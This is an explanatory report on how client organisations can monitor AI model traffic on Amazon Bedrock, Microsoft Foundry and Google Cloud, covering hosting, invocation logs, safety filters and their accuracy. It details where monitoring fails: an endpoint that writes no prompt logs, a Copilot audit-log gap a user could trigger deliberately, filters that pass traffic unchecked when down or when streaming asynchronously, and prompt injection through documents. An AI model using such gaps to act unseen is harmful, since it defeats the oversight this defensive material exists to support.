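# Real-time monitoring of AI use in cloud services, and the control it gives client organisations

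## Who is involved, and where a request can be watched

Most organisations that use large AI models rent access to them, either from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google or from the company that trained the model. Their software sends a question (the prompt) over the network and gets an answer back. Real-time monitoring means checking this traffic as it flows. Software records prompts and answers, blocks some, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

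The organisation that rents the model does part of this monitoring. The cloud company and the model's developer also monitor the same traffic, largely to find customers who break their terms of use. A tool built for one of these jobs may be little help with the other. A bank might know exactly which employee sent which prompt without knowing why the model's advice on overdrafts changed last week.

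Four parties take part in a request. The end user is the customer or employee who types the question. The client is the organisation that buys access to the model and builds something with it (the "deployer" in EU law). The cloud platform hosts models and sells access to them. The model developer trained the model, as OpenAI trained GPT and Anthropic trained Claude. One company can fill two of these roles. Google, for example, develops the Gemini models and sells them through its own cloud.

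The example throughout is a hypothetical bank. Its customer assistant makes 1,000,000 model requests a day, about twelve a second on average, and sends them all through a single service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person.

### Who runs the model

Whichever company runs the model handles the prompts, and the name on the invoice does not settle which company that is.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs everything on Amazon Bedrock, its model service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model and AWS copies the software into accounts that the Bedrock team controls, one per developer in each region. The developer has no access to those accounts, so Anthropic cannot read what the bank sends to Claude through Bedrock. Microsoft gives a similar assurance for the "Azure Direct Models" in Microsoft Foundry, its equivalent service. It hosts these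 models, which include OpenAI's, in its own cloud, Azure, and does not make prompts or answers available to OpenAI. Google's clients also send requests for outside developers' models, such as Claude and Mistral, to Google Cloud's own endpoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google handles limits, billing and data retention for Claude.

Claude in Microsoft Foundry works differently, and descriptions of it have quickly gone out of date. In April 2026, a Microsoft moderator told Meyer (2026), in the thread *Clarification Need* on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, that Anthropic ran the models on its own infrastructure. That is now true of only one of two options. In June, clients gained a version that runs on Azure machines (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). The former preview became the second option, which Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now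 generally available* labels "hosted on Anthropic". According to Microsoft, Anthropic still operates the model and processes the data in the Azure version.

A client can easily miss the choice between the two versions because, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, the default settings select the Azure version of any model that comes in both. Some models come in only one version. Anthropic offers Fable and Mythos, for example, only on its own infrastructure. With the Azure version, Anthropic stores any prompts and answers it retains on Azure, including content that its safety systems have flagged for review. Anthropic's systems elsewhere receive only data without prompts or answers, such as billing records and scores from its safety classifiers (models that rate text for signs of prohibited use). In July, flagged content could still leave Azure, according to InfoQ's *Claude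 Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

InfoQ also quoted an anonymous Reddit user who said that a big Dutch bank bars the use of Claude through Foundry. The claim is unverified, but other European practitioners in the same article had similar complaints. They objected that Foundry had no European processing zone for Claude and that an outside company operated the model. Clients can still choose only between global processing and a US zone.

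AWS also sells Claude through a second service, Claude Platform on AWS, whose name is easily confused with Bedrock. It opened to all customers on 11 May 2026. AWS handles login and billing, while Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts. At launch, AWS (2026) described the data as leaving its security boundary. Anthropic has since changed the arrangement. According to its *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic processes and stores traffic on AWS infrastructure for workspaces created on or after 18 September 2026, but may still do so elsewhere for older ones. A bank that buys Claude "through AWS" could therefore have either company reading its traffic, depending on which product its developers chose.

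A client can also skip the cloud platform and buy from the developer. The developer then checks the login, runs the model, applies its own safety checks and sends the bill.

### One request, step by step

If a customer asks the bank's assistant why a card payment failed, the request passes through nine steps. Different parties can observe and stop it at different steps.

| Step | Who can observe it | Who can stop it |
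|---|---|---|
| Client application | Client | Client |
| Login and permissions | Client and cloud platform (or the developer, in a direct purchase) | Either of them |
| Input filter | The company that runs the filter; the client sees the result | The filter, at the thresholds in force |
| Model | The company that runs the model | That company; the model may also refuse |
| Hidden reasoning | The company that runs the model; the client sees only what the interface returns | The company that runs the model |
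| Output filter | The company that runs the filter; the client sees the result | The filter, at the thresholds in force |
| Delivery | Client, then end user | Client, if its application holds the answer for a check |
| Log | Client, if it keeps one | Nobody: the answer has gone out |
| Later review | The cloud platform or developer, whichever does the review | Nobody can stop the answer; the reviewer can restrict future access |

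The first step is the only one where anyone knows for certain which customer is asking. The bank's application takes the question, adds the bank's standing instructions and perhaps some account data, and sends it all as a prompt. It can also refuse to send the prompt. In *Best Practices for Securely Deploying AI on Google Cloud*, Chuvakin and Urena assign this part of the work to the client, who checks inputs, sets permissions, keeps logs and responds to incidents. Their employer, Google, is responsible for the data centres, networks and underlying platform.

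At login, the cloud platform checks that the service account is allowed to use the model. All of the bank's million daily requests carry the same identity, so the platform cannot distinguish a pensioner with a declined card from a fraudster testing the assistant for weaknesses, unless the text of the prompt reveals the difference or the bank attaches its own identifier. Because the account is shared, suspending it would cut off the assistant for every customer at once.

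The request next reaches the input filter, an automated check that can block or alter a prompt before the model receives it. On Azure Direct Models, Microsoft checks prompts and answers for harmful content, using thresholds that the client can configure. A client can also put its own filter in the application, before the platform's.

The model then computes an answer. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before answering, and the client may receive all of that text, a summary, or none of it. This hardly matters for the failed card payment, but it matters more if the assistant rejects a customer's complaint and the bank has to explain why.

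After the output filter, the answer goes to the bank's application, where the bank has its last chance to hold it back before the customer sees it. Some applications show the answer word by word as the model produces it, which lets the customer start reading sooner but means the bank cannot hold back the words already shown.

Finally, the bank can store an invocation log, which records the call with its prompt and answer. For Claude in Foundry, Anthropic recommends logging activity on at least a 30-day rolling basis. Separately, the cloud platform or the developer may search the traffic for breaches of its terms. When Microsoft's system finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample of a client's prompts and answers for review, first by software and then, where necessary, by Microsoft staff. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS can email questions to the client and suspend access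 if the client does not reply. AWS sends these emails to the address on the AWS account, which at a large bank may not be one that the assistant's developers read.

### Three speeds

A check works in real time if it is fast enough to stop the answer or action it checks. Filters work in real time because they run as part of the request, so the customer waits a little longer and never receives a blocked answer.

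Alerts are slower. Software that watches logs or account activity may notify someone within minutes, which vendors call near real time. Chuvakin and Urena, for example, describe a Google tool that detects changes to AI settings and security policies in near real time. An alert at this speed can interrupt a thief who plans to use a stolen login all night, but it can't help a customer who has already read a wrong answer. If the alert takes ten minutes, the bank's assistant makes about 7,000 more requests in that time.

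Review after the fact can take days. For certain models on Bedrock, AWS keeps traffic for up to 30 days so that software can search it offline for patterns of abuse across many requests, which no check on a single prompt could reveal. Some abuse detection also acts as a filter. AWS automatically checks images for child sexual abuse material, and that system may block a request immediately.

### How people use the model, and how the model behaves

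These tools can be sorted by what they monitor as well as by speed. Some monitoring covers how people use the model, such as when a customer tries to get the assistant to write a phishing email or a criminal has stolen the service account's credentials. Other monitoring covers the model's own output, which can be bad even when everyone has behaved properly. For example, the assistant may state a fee that doesn't exist, or start to answer a familiar question differently after an update.

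Cloud platforms' abuse monitoring mostly concerns how clients use the service. Microsoft designed its system to find recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of its code of conduct or product terms. AWS makes the client responsible for both its end users' inputs and the model's outputs. A polite but wrong statement about overdraft charges breaks no code of conduct, so there is little reason to expect either company's monitoring to find it, and the bank has to check for such errors itself.

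The client can buy software to check the behaviour of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as databases or email. Microsoft advertises continuous evaluations in Foundry that test whether an agent's responses match the client's expectations, and that can block responses that break rules before users see them. The client must already have worked out what it expects, however, and Microsoft's announcement gives no error rates.

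Some incidents involve both misuse by an outsider and misbehaviour by the model. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker writes text that manipulates the model, perhaps in a document that the assistant will later read. A tool that detects only one of these problems may miss the connection between them.

### How often a check is wrong

Three figures describe the accuracy of an automated check. The detection rate is the share of truly harmful requests that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. If $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $b$ the fraction of all requests that are harmful, then

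$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

A check can have a good detection rate and a good false positive rate but very low precision. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the bank's million daily requests are harmful, and that a check has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 harmful requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate ones, so its precision is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. At one minute per flag, the bank would need 21 people working eight-hour shifts to read them all. If the check blocks requests instead of flagging them, nobody has to read them, but it blocks roughly 10,000 legitimate requests a day and still lets ten harmful ones through.

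Precision is low because harmful requests are so rare. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same check would have a precision of about 48%. With only 100 harmful requests, precision would be only about 8% even if the bank cut the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%.

Some of these figures are also harder than others for the bank to measure on live traffic. It can estimate precision by reading a sample of the flags. To estimate the detection rate, it must also find harmful requests that the check missed, which means reading a large amount of unflagged traffic, nearly all of it innocent. Measuring the model's own behaviour adds a further difficulty, because someone must first decide what the right answer would have been.

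### Four tests of meaningful oversight

A client has meaningful oversight of a model, as distinct from oversight of its own staff and customers, if it passes four tests:

1. It can see the relevant behaviour. For the bank, this means the prompt and the answer, and for longer tasks the steps in between.
2. It can judge whether the behaviour is wrong. A store of a million answers a day is of little use without a standard to hold them against and some workable way to apply it.
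3. It can act before harm is done. For a wrong answer that means before delivery, and for an agent that moves money, before the payment.
4. It can check what the provider says about the model and about the provider's own handling of the traffic.

The fourth test already applies to the question of who can read the bank's prompts, because the answers above come almost entirely from the companies' own documentation. A client with permission to switch off data storage for abuse monitoring can confirm in Microsoft's Azure portal that the "ContentLogging" setting reads "false". That is more than a promise in a contract, but the value still comes from Microsoft's own system.

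## What a client's own logs record

A client can keep three kinds of records about its model traffic. Usage metrics are running totals of calls, errors, delays and tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text). An audit trail records the caller and model for each call. Invocation logs hold the prompts and answers. If a customer complains that a bank's assistant misled her about an overdraft, only the invocation log can show whether she is right. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, invocation logging is off until the client turns it on.

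### Metrics and audit trails

Bedrock's metrics cover the number of calls, their duration, input and output tokens, errors, and calls that AWS throttled because of usage limits. Clients can set alarms on these figures, according to AWS's *Model Invocations*. Microsoft also collects metrics for models in Foundry automatically, and Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration* lists separate timings for the first and last byte of a response. The bank could learn from metrics that its assistant's answers had doubled in average length overnight, but not what the extra words were.

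AWS switches on its audit trail service, CloudTrail, for every new account. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, an entry identifies who made the request, when, from which network address and for which model. In AWS's sample entry for a model call, the request section contains only the model's name and the response section is empty. The bank could therefore see that its service account called a model at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar address, which helps to catch a stolen login, but it could not read the prompt. To keep entries permanently, the client has to set up a "trail" that copies them to its own storage. Otherwise it can view only recent ones.

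Each streamed answer, which the customer sees word by word, leaves two log entries. The second appears when the answer is complete, because AWS can't count its tokens until then. An analyst who counted every entry would conclude that the bank's assistant made two million calls a day instead of one million. The second entry also records the Region (a geographic group of data centres) where the model ran, which can differ from the one the bank called.

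### Bedrock's invocation log, field by field

A client must turn on invocation logging separately in each account and each Region. If the bank runs its assistant from Frankfurt and adds Ireland as a backup, calls made in Ireland are not logged until someone turns on logging there too. The client chooses which kinds of data to log, such as text or images, and that choice applies to every model that handles them. To log the customer assistant but not a staff tool for questions about sick leave, the bank would need to separate the two, for instance by using different accounts.

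AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* lists the contents of a record. Apart from two fields that describe the record's own format, they are:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `timestamp`, `accountId`, `region` | When and where the client made the call |
| `requestId` | A unique identifier for the call |
| `operation` | The type of call, such as `Converse` |
| `modelId` | The model, or the routing profile that the client called |
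| `identity.arn` | The login behind the call, with its role and session name |
| `requestMetadata` | Labels that the client attached, if any |
| `inputBodyJson`, `inputTokenCount` | The whole request and its length |
| `outputBodyJson`, `outputTokenCount` | The whole response and its length |

Bedrock fills in everything except `requestMetadata`. The "whole request" includes the customer's question, the bank's standing instructions, any account data the application added and, in most chat applications, the conversation so far.

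Bedrock stores requests and responses of up to 100 KB each (very roughly 15,000 words of English) in the log record itself. It puts longer ones, and all images, in separate files in S3, Amazon's file storage, and leaves a reference in the log. A client that sends its logs only to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, may therefore lose the text of its longest conversations unless it also names an S3 location.

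CloudWatch receives each record as a separate event, while S3 receives compressed batches. AWS's *Per-request metadata tagging* describes cost estimates computed from these logs as near real time. A client could search the logs for bad answers at the same speed.

The logs also do not record what the customer saw. Bedrock logs the model's answer, but the bank's application may have shortened it, replaced it with an apology or failed to display it.

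### An endpoint without invocation logs

Bedrock accepts requests at two network addresses, or endpoints, called `bedrock-runtime` and `bedrock-mantle`. AWS added the second in December 2025, with interfaces compatible with OpenAI's so that clients could bring over existing software with few changes. Invocation logging captures calls through the same interfaces on `bedrock-runtime` but does not capture any calls through `bedrock-mantle`, so two applications with nearly identical code can differ in whether their prompts are logged.

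In *Bedrock Mantle Endpoint Activity Missing from CloudWatch Model Invocation Logs*, a thread on AWS's support forum, a client with logging switched on could see its usage on the bill but found its logs empty. AWS replied that this was expected and suggested, among other workarounds, that the client log the calls in its own application. The client had hoped at least for alerts on sudden jumps in usage, and AWS has since addressed that need. *Amazon Bedrock adds Amazon CloudWatch metrics for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs* (2026) announced counts of calls, tokens and client errors for the endpoint, though these metrics don't include the text of the calls.

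AWS's *APIs supported by Amazon Bedrock* had recommended the `bedrock-mantle` endpoint "whenever possible". On 15 August 2026, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, AWS switched to recommending `bedrock-runtime` for new applications. It also told existing users of `bedrock-mantle` that they did not need to change anything. Their software works without changes, but a client that followed the earlier advice may still have no invocation logs. Some clients also have a reason to stay, because some features are available only on `bedrock-mantle`. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* lists these, including web searches that run on AWS's side and long tasks that run in the background.

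CloudTrail records the main text calls on `bedrock-runtime` by default and at no charge. It can also record `bedrock-mantle` calls, but the client must switch this on and pay for it, as AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains. Like the `bedrock-runtime` entries, these leave out the prompt and answer; they show the caller, the model and a few settings. They also carry a different source name, so a security team's existing searches for Bedrock activity will miss them. If the bank uses this endpoint and wants the prompts and answers, its own application has to save them.

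### Google's samples and Microsoft's diagnostic logs

Google's equivalent, described in Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses*, records requests and responses for Gemini and Claude models in a table in BigQuery, Google's database service for large-scale analysis. The client configures logging for each model separately, so a bank that moves to a newer Gemini model must switch logging on again. Google does not log a request and response that together exceed 10 MB. For Gemini, the model version field often contains only "default".

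Clients can save on storage by logging only a random fraction of requests. At a rate of 10%, the bank would keep about 100,000 a day, enough to estimate how common a fault is. If 1% of answers contained a recognisable error, a day's sample would usually give a figure within 0.06 percentage points of the true rate. The sample is less suitable for answering a complaint, because nine times out of ten the answer in question would have no record of its own. If the application resends earlier messages, a later record from the same conversation might include the answer, unless it was the last one in the conversation.

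Microsoft's diagnostic logs aren't sent anywhere until the client chooses a destination, according to *Azure AI Foundry Diagnostic Logging with Terraform*, a developer's blog post. One of the four log categories is called "Request and Response Logs", but in a test reported by the blog Journey of the Geek (2023), none of Azure's logs contained prompts or answers. The logs also didn't identify the caller, and the last part of the network address was hidden. Microsoft had added the caller's directory ID by January 2024. It may have changed more since then, so a client should make a test call and check what is logged before relying on the category's name.

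A client that wants to log the text of its exchanges with models on Azure can put Microsoft's API Management gateway between its applications and the models. Microsoft says the gateway can log token counts, the model's name and, optionally, the messages. It can't log calls from an application that connects directly to the model. Foundry can also store conversations if the application asks it to. However, according to a reply in *Responses api calls are not being stored like Completions for OpenAI models*, a thread on Microsoft's forum, this worked for OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface but not for the newer Responses interface. As with `bedrock-mantle`, a client that switched to the newer interface could lose its record without seeing an error message.

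| | Amazon Bedrock | Google | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Text logging off | Text logging off | Metrics on; diagnostic logs need a destination |
| One setting covers | An account in a Region | A model in a project and location | A resource |
| Prompts and answers | All, if switched on | All or a random sample, if switched on | Optional, through the gateway |
| Main gap | `bedrock-mantle` calls | Pairs over 10 MB | Calls that bypass the gateway |
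| Where records go | CloudWatch or S3 | BigQuery | The client's Azure Monitor workspace |

With all three, the records go to storage that the client rents, so the client pays for the space and has to decide how long to keep them. If an average record took up 10 KB, the bank's assistant would produce about 10 GB a day, or 3.65 TB a year. Providers can also charge for producing the records. Microsoft lists an export cost for one of its four categories, the log of Azure OpenAI request usage.

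### The identity gap

The bank's assistant uses a single service account, so `identity.arn` has the same value in every record and doesn't show which customer made the request. AWS's *Frequently asked questions* confirms that Bedrock records a shared gateway as the caller. If the bank also routes its other AI tools through one, the log doesn't show which application made the request either.

AWS suggests two remedies. In the first, the gateway obtains temporary credentials for each user and puts the user's name in the session name, which Bedrock logs automatically. The gateway has to manage separate credentials for each person, so this suits a few thousand employees better than millions of customers.

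The second remedy is to attach labels to each call, and Bedrock copies these labels into `requestMetadata`. A call can carry up to 16 labels, each with a value of up to 256 characters. Labels worked only with Bedrock's Converse interface until May 2026, when AWS extended them to the older InvokeModel calls (*Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution*, 2026). They still do not work on `bedrock-mantle`, or with the Responses interface on `bedrock-runtime`.

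AWS has no setting that makes labels compulsory. If a programmer forgets to add them to a new feature, its requests still go through but appear in the log without a customer or session. AWS recommends adding the labels in a single piece of software that every request must pass through. It also warns against putting personal information in them, although its own sample code on the same page labels a request with a user's email address. The bank would do better to follow the warning, for example by labelling each request with a random session number and keeping the list that links session numbers to customers in a separate database.

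Google's log table has no column for the caller. Azure's directory ID would identify the bank's service account, much as Bedrock's field does. On any of these platforms, the bank's application has to supply the link to a customer.

### A minimal useful record

To investigate a single complaint, the bank needs roughly these fields:

```
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:14:03Z",
  "request_id": "abcd1234",
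  "session": "s-58213",
  "customer_key": "c-90417",
  "application": "customer-assistant",
  "instructions_version": "2026-09-28",
  "caller": "assistant-service-account",
  "model": "exact model name and version",
  "region": "eu-central-1",
  "prompt": "text, or a pointer to it",
  "model_answer": "text, or a pointer to it",
  "delivered": "unchanged, altered or withheld",
  "filter_result": "none",
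  "input_tokens": 1840,
  "output_tokens": 212,
  "error": null
}
```

Bedrock's log records the time, the request ID, the caller, the model, the Region, the text and the token counts. The bank can send the session, the customer key, the application and the version of its standing instructions as labels. The version lets the bank check whether its own staff edited the instructions on the day the assistant began to give odd answers, which it should rule out before blaming the model.

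The `delivered` field cannot be a label, because the bank attaches labels when it sends the request, before it knows what will happen to the answer. The application has to write this field to its own log, along with Bedrock's request ID, so that an investigator can join the two records. For an assistant that also searches databases or makes payments, even the joined record lacks enough detail, and the bank needs a trace that links every step.

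Each platform gives these fields different names. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the data that software emits about its own operation, defines common names for generative AI, such as `gen_ai.request.model` for the model and `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` for the length of the prompt. These conventions make it easier to combine records from several platforms. Google can add a column in OpenTelemetry format to its BigQuery table if the client asks. The conventions treat the text of messages as optional, so a system can follow the standard and still store no prompts.

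The bank's employees may also use ChatGPT or Claude as chat products, and those conversations never pass through its Bedrock account. For their enterprise plans, OpenAI and Anthropic each offer a Compliance API, which lets a company's archiving or security software fetch conversations and records of activity. The identity gap is much smaller here because each employee signs in with their own account. The software fetches conversations after they have taken place, so the exports can help with investigations but can't block an answer. They also don't include the customer assistant's requests, which come from the bank's own program, so the bank still needs separate logs for those.

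### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

Every stored prompt is a second copy of something a customer told the bank in confidence. Customers who ask about overdrafts mention redundancies, divorces and illnesses. If the application resends the conversation with each new question, a ten-question chat leaves the customer's first message in ten records. Engineers who have no access to the bank's account database may be able to search these records when fixing faults.

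Organisations usually protect sensitive details in logs by masking them and limiting who can read the rest. AWS directs clients that log prompts to CloudWatch's masking feature. Masking works well on data with a fixed format, such as card numbers, but not on a sentence like "my husband has just lost his job", which has no format to match. Masking can also destroy evidence, such as a customer's balance that an investigator needs to see because the assistant misread it.

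Access limits can protect some of the private details that masking misses. The bank could let most engineers see only the metadata and masked text, and give a few investigators access to the originals when there is a specific complaint. It could delete the text after a few months and keep the metadata for longer. It could also store text only for conversations that a customer disputes or a filter flags, though Bedrock's logging has no such setting, so the bank would have to build one. Storing only those conversations would greatly reduce the private material held, but the bank could not later search for errors that nobody noticed at the time.

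A client's logs can still capture secrets when text logging is off. When a client records `bedrock-mantle` calls in CloudTrail, AWS copies any metadata the client supplies into the entry word for word. AWS warns clients not to put passwords or other secrets in that metadata.

### When entries are missing

In 2025, some customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, had incomplete audit logs. This would have misled anyone who treated a missing entry as evidence that nothing happened, as investigators often do. On 4 July, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, noticed that Copilot sometimes opened a file and returned information from it without a matching entry in the customer's log. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, his account for Pistachio, describes how he found the fault by chance while testing a product,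 and then found that a user could also cause it deliberately. An employee could have read confidential files through Copilot without leaving the usual evidence.

Korman reported the fault at once, and Microsoft released the full fix on 17 August. Microsoft rated the fault "important", one level below "critical", and issued no CVE, the public identifier security teams use to track known flaws. On 14 August it told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers, who could still learn of the gap from his post and from press coverage such as heise online's *AI assistant*. Microsoft argued that customers had nothing to do because it would install the fix automatically. That makes sense for the software but not for the old logs, because a company that had used them to rule out a leak in June might have wanted to reopen the case.

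Most public information about Microsoft's handling of the fault comes from Korman, whose post is the only report listed under the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. The fault itself is better supported, since Microsoft fixed it and, according to heise online, another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described it at a security conference in August 2024. It is unclear how many entries were missing. Korman thought any organisation with Copilot licences probably had an incomplete log, but he gave no count.

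A second Microsoft product, Copilot Studio, had a similar problem within weeks. Knowles (2026) tested this tool for building AI agents for *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, working on behalf of Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. According to Microsoft's documentation, certain administrative changes should have been logged, but four types of log entry did not appear. The missing entries included those for changes to an agent's login requirements and to the recording of its conversations. Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, but by November two had again become unreliable. In March 2026 its engineers said they could not reproduce the remaining fault.

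People found both faults by performing a known action and then looking for its log entry. The bank can do the same on a schedule by sending a harmless test request through each endpoint and Region it uses. It has to allow for delay, as Knowles did by waiting 24 hours before concluding that a Microsoft entry was missing. It can also compare totals. If its application counted 1,000,000 requests yesterday and the invocation log holds 940,000, one of the counts is wrong. The bank can also check its bill, which is how the client on AWS's forum noticed the problem. But AWS groups charges by the hour or day without identifying individual requests, so the bill can show that records are missing but not which ones.

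## Filters that check prompts and answers as they pass

A filter can stop a customer from seeing an answer from the bank's assistant, whereas a log only lets the bank review the answer afterwards. Software sends each prompt and answer to one or more safety classifiers, which rate the text for categories such as hate speech or attempts to override the assistant's instructions. Thresholds on these ratings determine whether the text is allowed, flagged, partly masked or blocked, and the application receives the result.

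On Amazon Bedrock, the client builds a set of filters, called a "guardrail", and names it in the call to the model. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Bedrock applies all the input filters in parallel to save time. If one of them blocks the prompt, the application gets a message that the client wrote in advance, and the client pays for the filters but not for the model. If the prompt passes, Bedrock checks the model's answer too. It then delivers the answer unchanged, masks personal data in it or replaces it with the prepared message.

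Azure leaves more of this to the application. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt produces an error, and a blocked answer usually arrives empty, with the label `content_filter`. The bank's programmers have to handle both cases, or a customer who mentions a violent ex-husband while asking about a joint account may see only an error code.

### What each platform checks

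The three platforms look for similar things, but only Azure's filters are on from the start.

| | Bedrock Guardrails | Azure content filters | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Hate speech, harassment, sexual content, dangerous content, child sexual abuse material |
| Prompt attacks | Yes | Yes (Prompt Shields) | Yes |
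| Personal data | Block or mask | Filter in answers | Block or mask |
| Forbidden topics | Topics and words that the client chooses | Not among the standard categories | Custom topics |
| Answers unsupported by a source | Yes | Yes, in some regions | Not among the listed filters |
| At the start | Off until the client attaches a guardrail | On | Off until the client connects it |

A client forbids a topic on Bedrock by describing it in ordinary language. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a bank that blocks illegal investment advice. Word filters catch only exact matches, such as a competitor's name. None of Bedrock's filters checks the model's reasoning text.

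Microsoft's Prompt Shields check for two kinds of prompt attack, and the results can feed security alerts. In the first kind, the user tries to persuade the model to break its rules. In the second, a document contains a prompt injection, and the check works only if the application marks that document in the prompt. Similarly, if the bank marks a document in Bedrock as the source for an accuracy check, the other filters skip it unless the bank marks it for them as well.

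Model Armor works with models on any cloud. It checks each prompt and answer separately, without the earlier conversation, so it has almost nothing to rate in a reply such as "yes, do that for both of them". In most setups it only returns a verdict, and the service that called it has to do the blocking. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the tool's basic personal data filter covers a short list of mainly American data types, so a European bank would need the advanced version.

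Sensitive text that a filter blocks can still end up in the client's records. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that blocked content appears as plain text in Bedrock's invocation logs. If a bank's customer types her card number and the filter blocks the message, the bank's log still records the number, even though the model never receives it. AWS points out that clients can turn the log off, but the bank would then lose its evidence for complaints.

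### Thresholds, and who may lower them

Bedrock and Model Armor rate how confident the classifier is that text belongs to a harmful category, while Azure rates how severe the harm is, from safe to high. A mild insult can therefore score high in Bedrock or Model Armor and low in Azure.

AWS and Google also use the same words in opposite senses, as a comparison of Google's overview with AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* shows:

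| What the filter blocks | Bedrock setting | Model Armor setting |
|---|---|---|
| Only text rated harmful with high confidence | Low | High |
| High or medium confidence | Medium | Medium and above |
| High, medium or low confidence | High | Low and above |

A bank that moved from Bedrock to Google and kept its setting of "High" would go from the strictest filter to the most lenient.

Azure blocks content of medium and high severity by default, and any client can move that threshold up or down. To switch the harm filters partly or fully off, a client needs Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" may apply, and in late 2025 Microsoft was not adding clients to that group. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, as it stood in early 2025, any client could turn off the check for prompt attacks, in which users try to manipulate the assistant,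 without approval.

AWS lets clients configure every filter in Guardrails, and Google lets them configure all but the one for child sexual abuse material. Google also offers "floor settings", which let a bank's security team set a minimum that every project's configuration has to meet. Some model developers also run their own classifiers, which the client cannot switch off.

Azure also lets requests through unfiltered when its filter is down or too slow, and the application still receives the usual success code. The only sign is an error message in the field `content_filter_results`. The bank can program its assistant to withhold any answer that carries this message, but customers would then get no answers whenever the filter fails.

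Filters can also change while the client's settings stay the same. AWS periodically and automatically updates the models behind Guardrails, so a threshold that the bank tuned in spring may block different messages by summer. AWS recommends that clients keep testing. The bank could run the same few hundred sample messages every week to detect changes in what the filter blocks.

### Checking an answer while the customer reads it

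Many assistants show the answer as the model writes it, but a classifier needs a stretch of text to rate. Azure and Bedrock each offer two ways to deal with this.

By default, both platforms hold back each portion of the answer until it has passed the filter, so the customer sees text arrive in blocks. If a later block fails, the answer breaks off and the customer keeps the part that came before. That can mislead the customer if the missing part held the conditions of an offer.

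In the asynchronous mode, the text goes out at once while the filter runs alongside, so the customer may read harmful text before the filter catches it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 170 words of English. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* promises to block later portions as soon as the filter identifies a problem, but gives no limit in characters or seconds. Bedrock also can't mask personal data in this mode. Programmers can build an application to remove words from the screen when a late warning arrives.

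Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, which would include the bank's assistant. A programmer might still switch modes for speed. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the popular programming toolkit AI SDK, says users have reported that the asynchronous filter fixes slow, jerky answers. A programmer who switches for this reason also lets customers see unchecked text.

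Google added checks for streamed text to Model Armor more recently, in May 2026, and made them generally available on 10 July, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. In August 2025, however, Google Cloud listed Model Armor's built-in connection to Gemini for non-streamed answers only, and *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* still names only `generateContent`, the call that returns a whole answer at once. A bank that streams Gemini's answers should test whether the built-in check covers them.

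Clients can also reach Model Armor through another company's gateway, which then controls what customers see. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* warns that unsafe text may appear briefly before the gateway cuts the answer off. Bifrost, a competing gateway, holds a streamed answer until it is complete and then checks all of it, so customers never see unchecked text but have to wait for the whole answer.

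### How accurate the filters are

Independent tests of the cloud platforms' own filters are scarce. *Poly-Guard* (2025) ran two of them on requests and conversations in 27 categories drawn from the EU's AI Act. It reported an F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

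A perfect filter scores 1, and a filter that does badly on either measure scores close to 0. Bedrock Guardrails averaged 0.283, with scores ranging from 0 to 0.655 across categories. Azure Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, averaged 0.002 and scored zero in 21 of the 27 categories. Llama Guard 2, a free classifier from Meta, averaged 0.478.

A mismatch between the test and the product probably explains much of Azure's very poor result. Azure's harm filters screen for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The AI Act also prohibits some kinds of social scoring, for example, and a politely worded request for help with that contains none of the four. The test is therefore poor evidence of how well Azure catches hate speech, though it is better evidence that a bank can't use a general harm filter to enforce a law. Bedrock's figure may also be out of date, because AWS launched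 a new version of its filters, the Standard tier, in the month the study appeared.

Two studies give error rates for classifiers that a client could run itself. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them on prompts, models' reasoning and final answers. PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones, and the study counted both rates as low. Others, including Google's ShieldGemma series, wrongly flagged safe text far more often than they missed unsafe text. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) found that much smaller shares of its own set of harmless prompts were wrongly flagged: 0.1% by Llama Guard 4, 0.6% by PromptGuard, 1.6% by the paper's own detector and 2.2% by OpenAI's moderation service.

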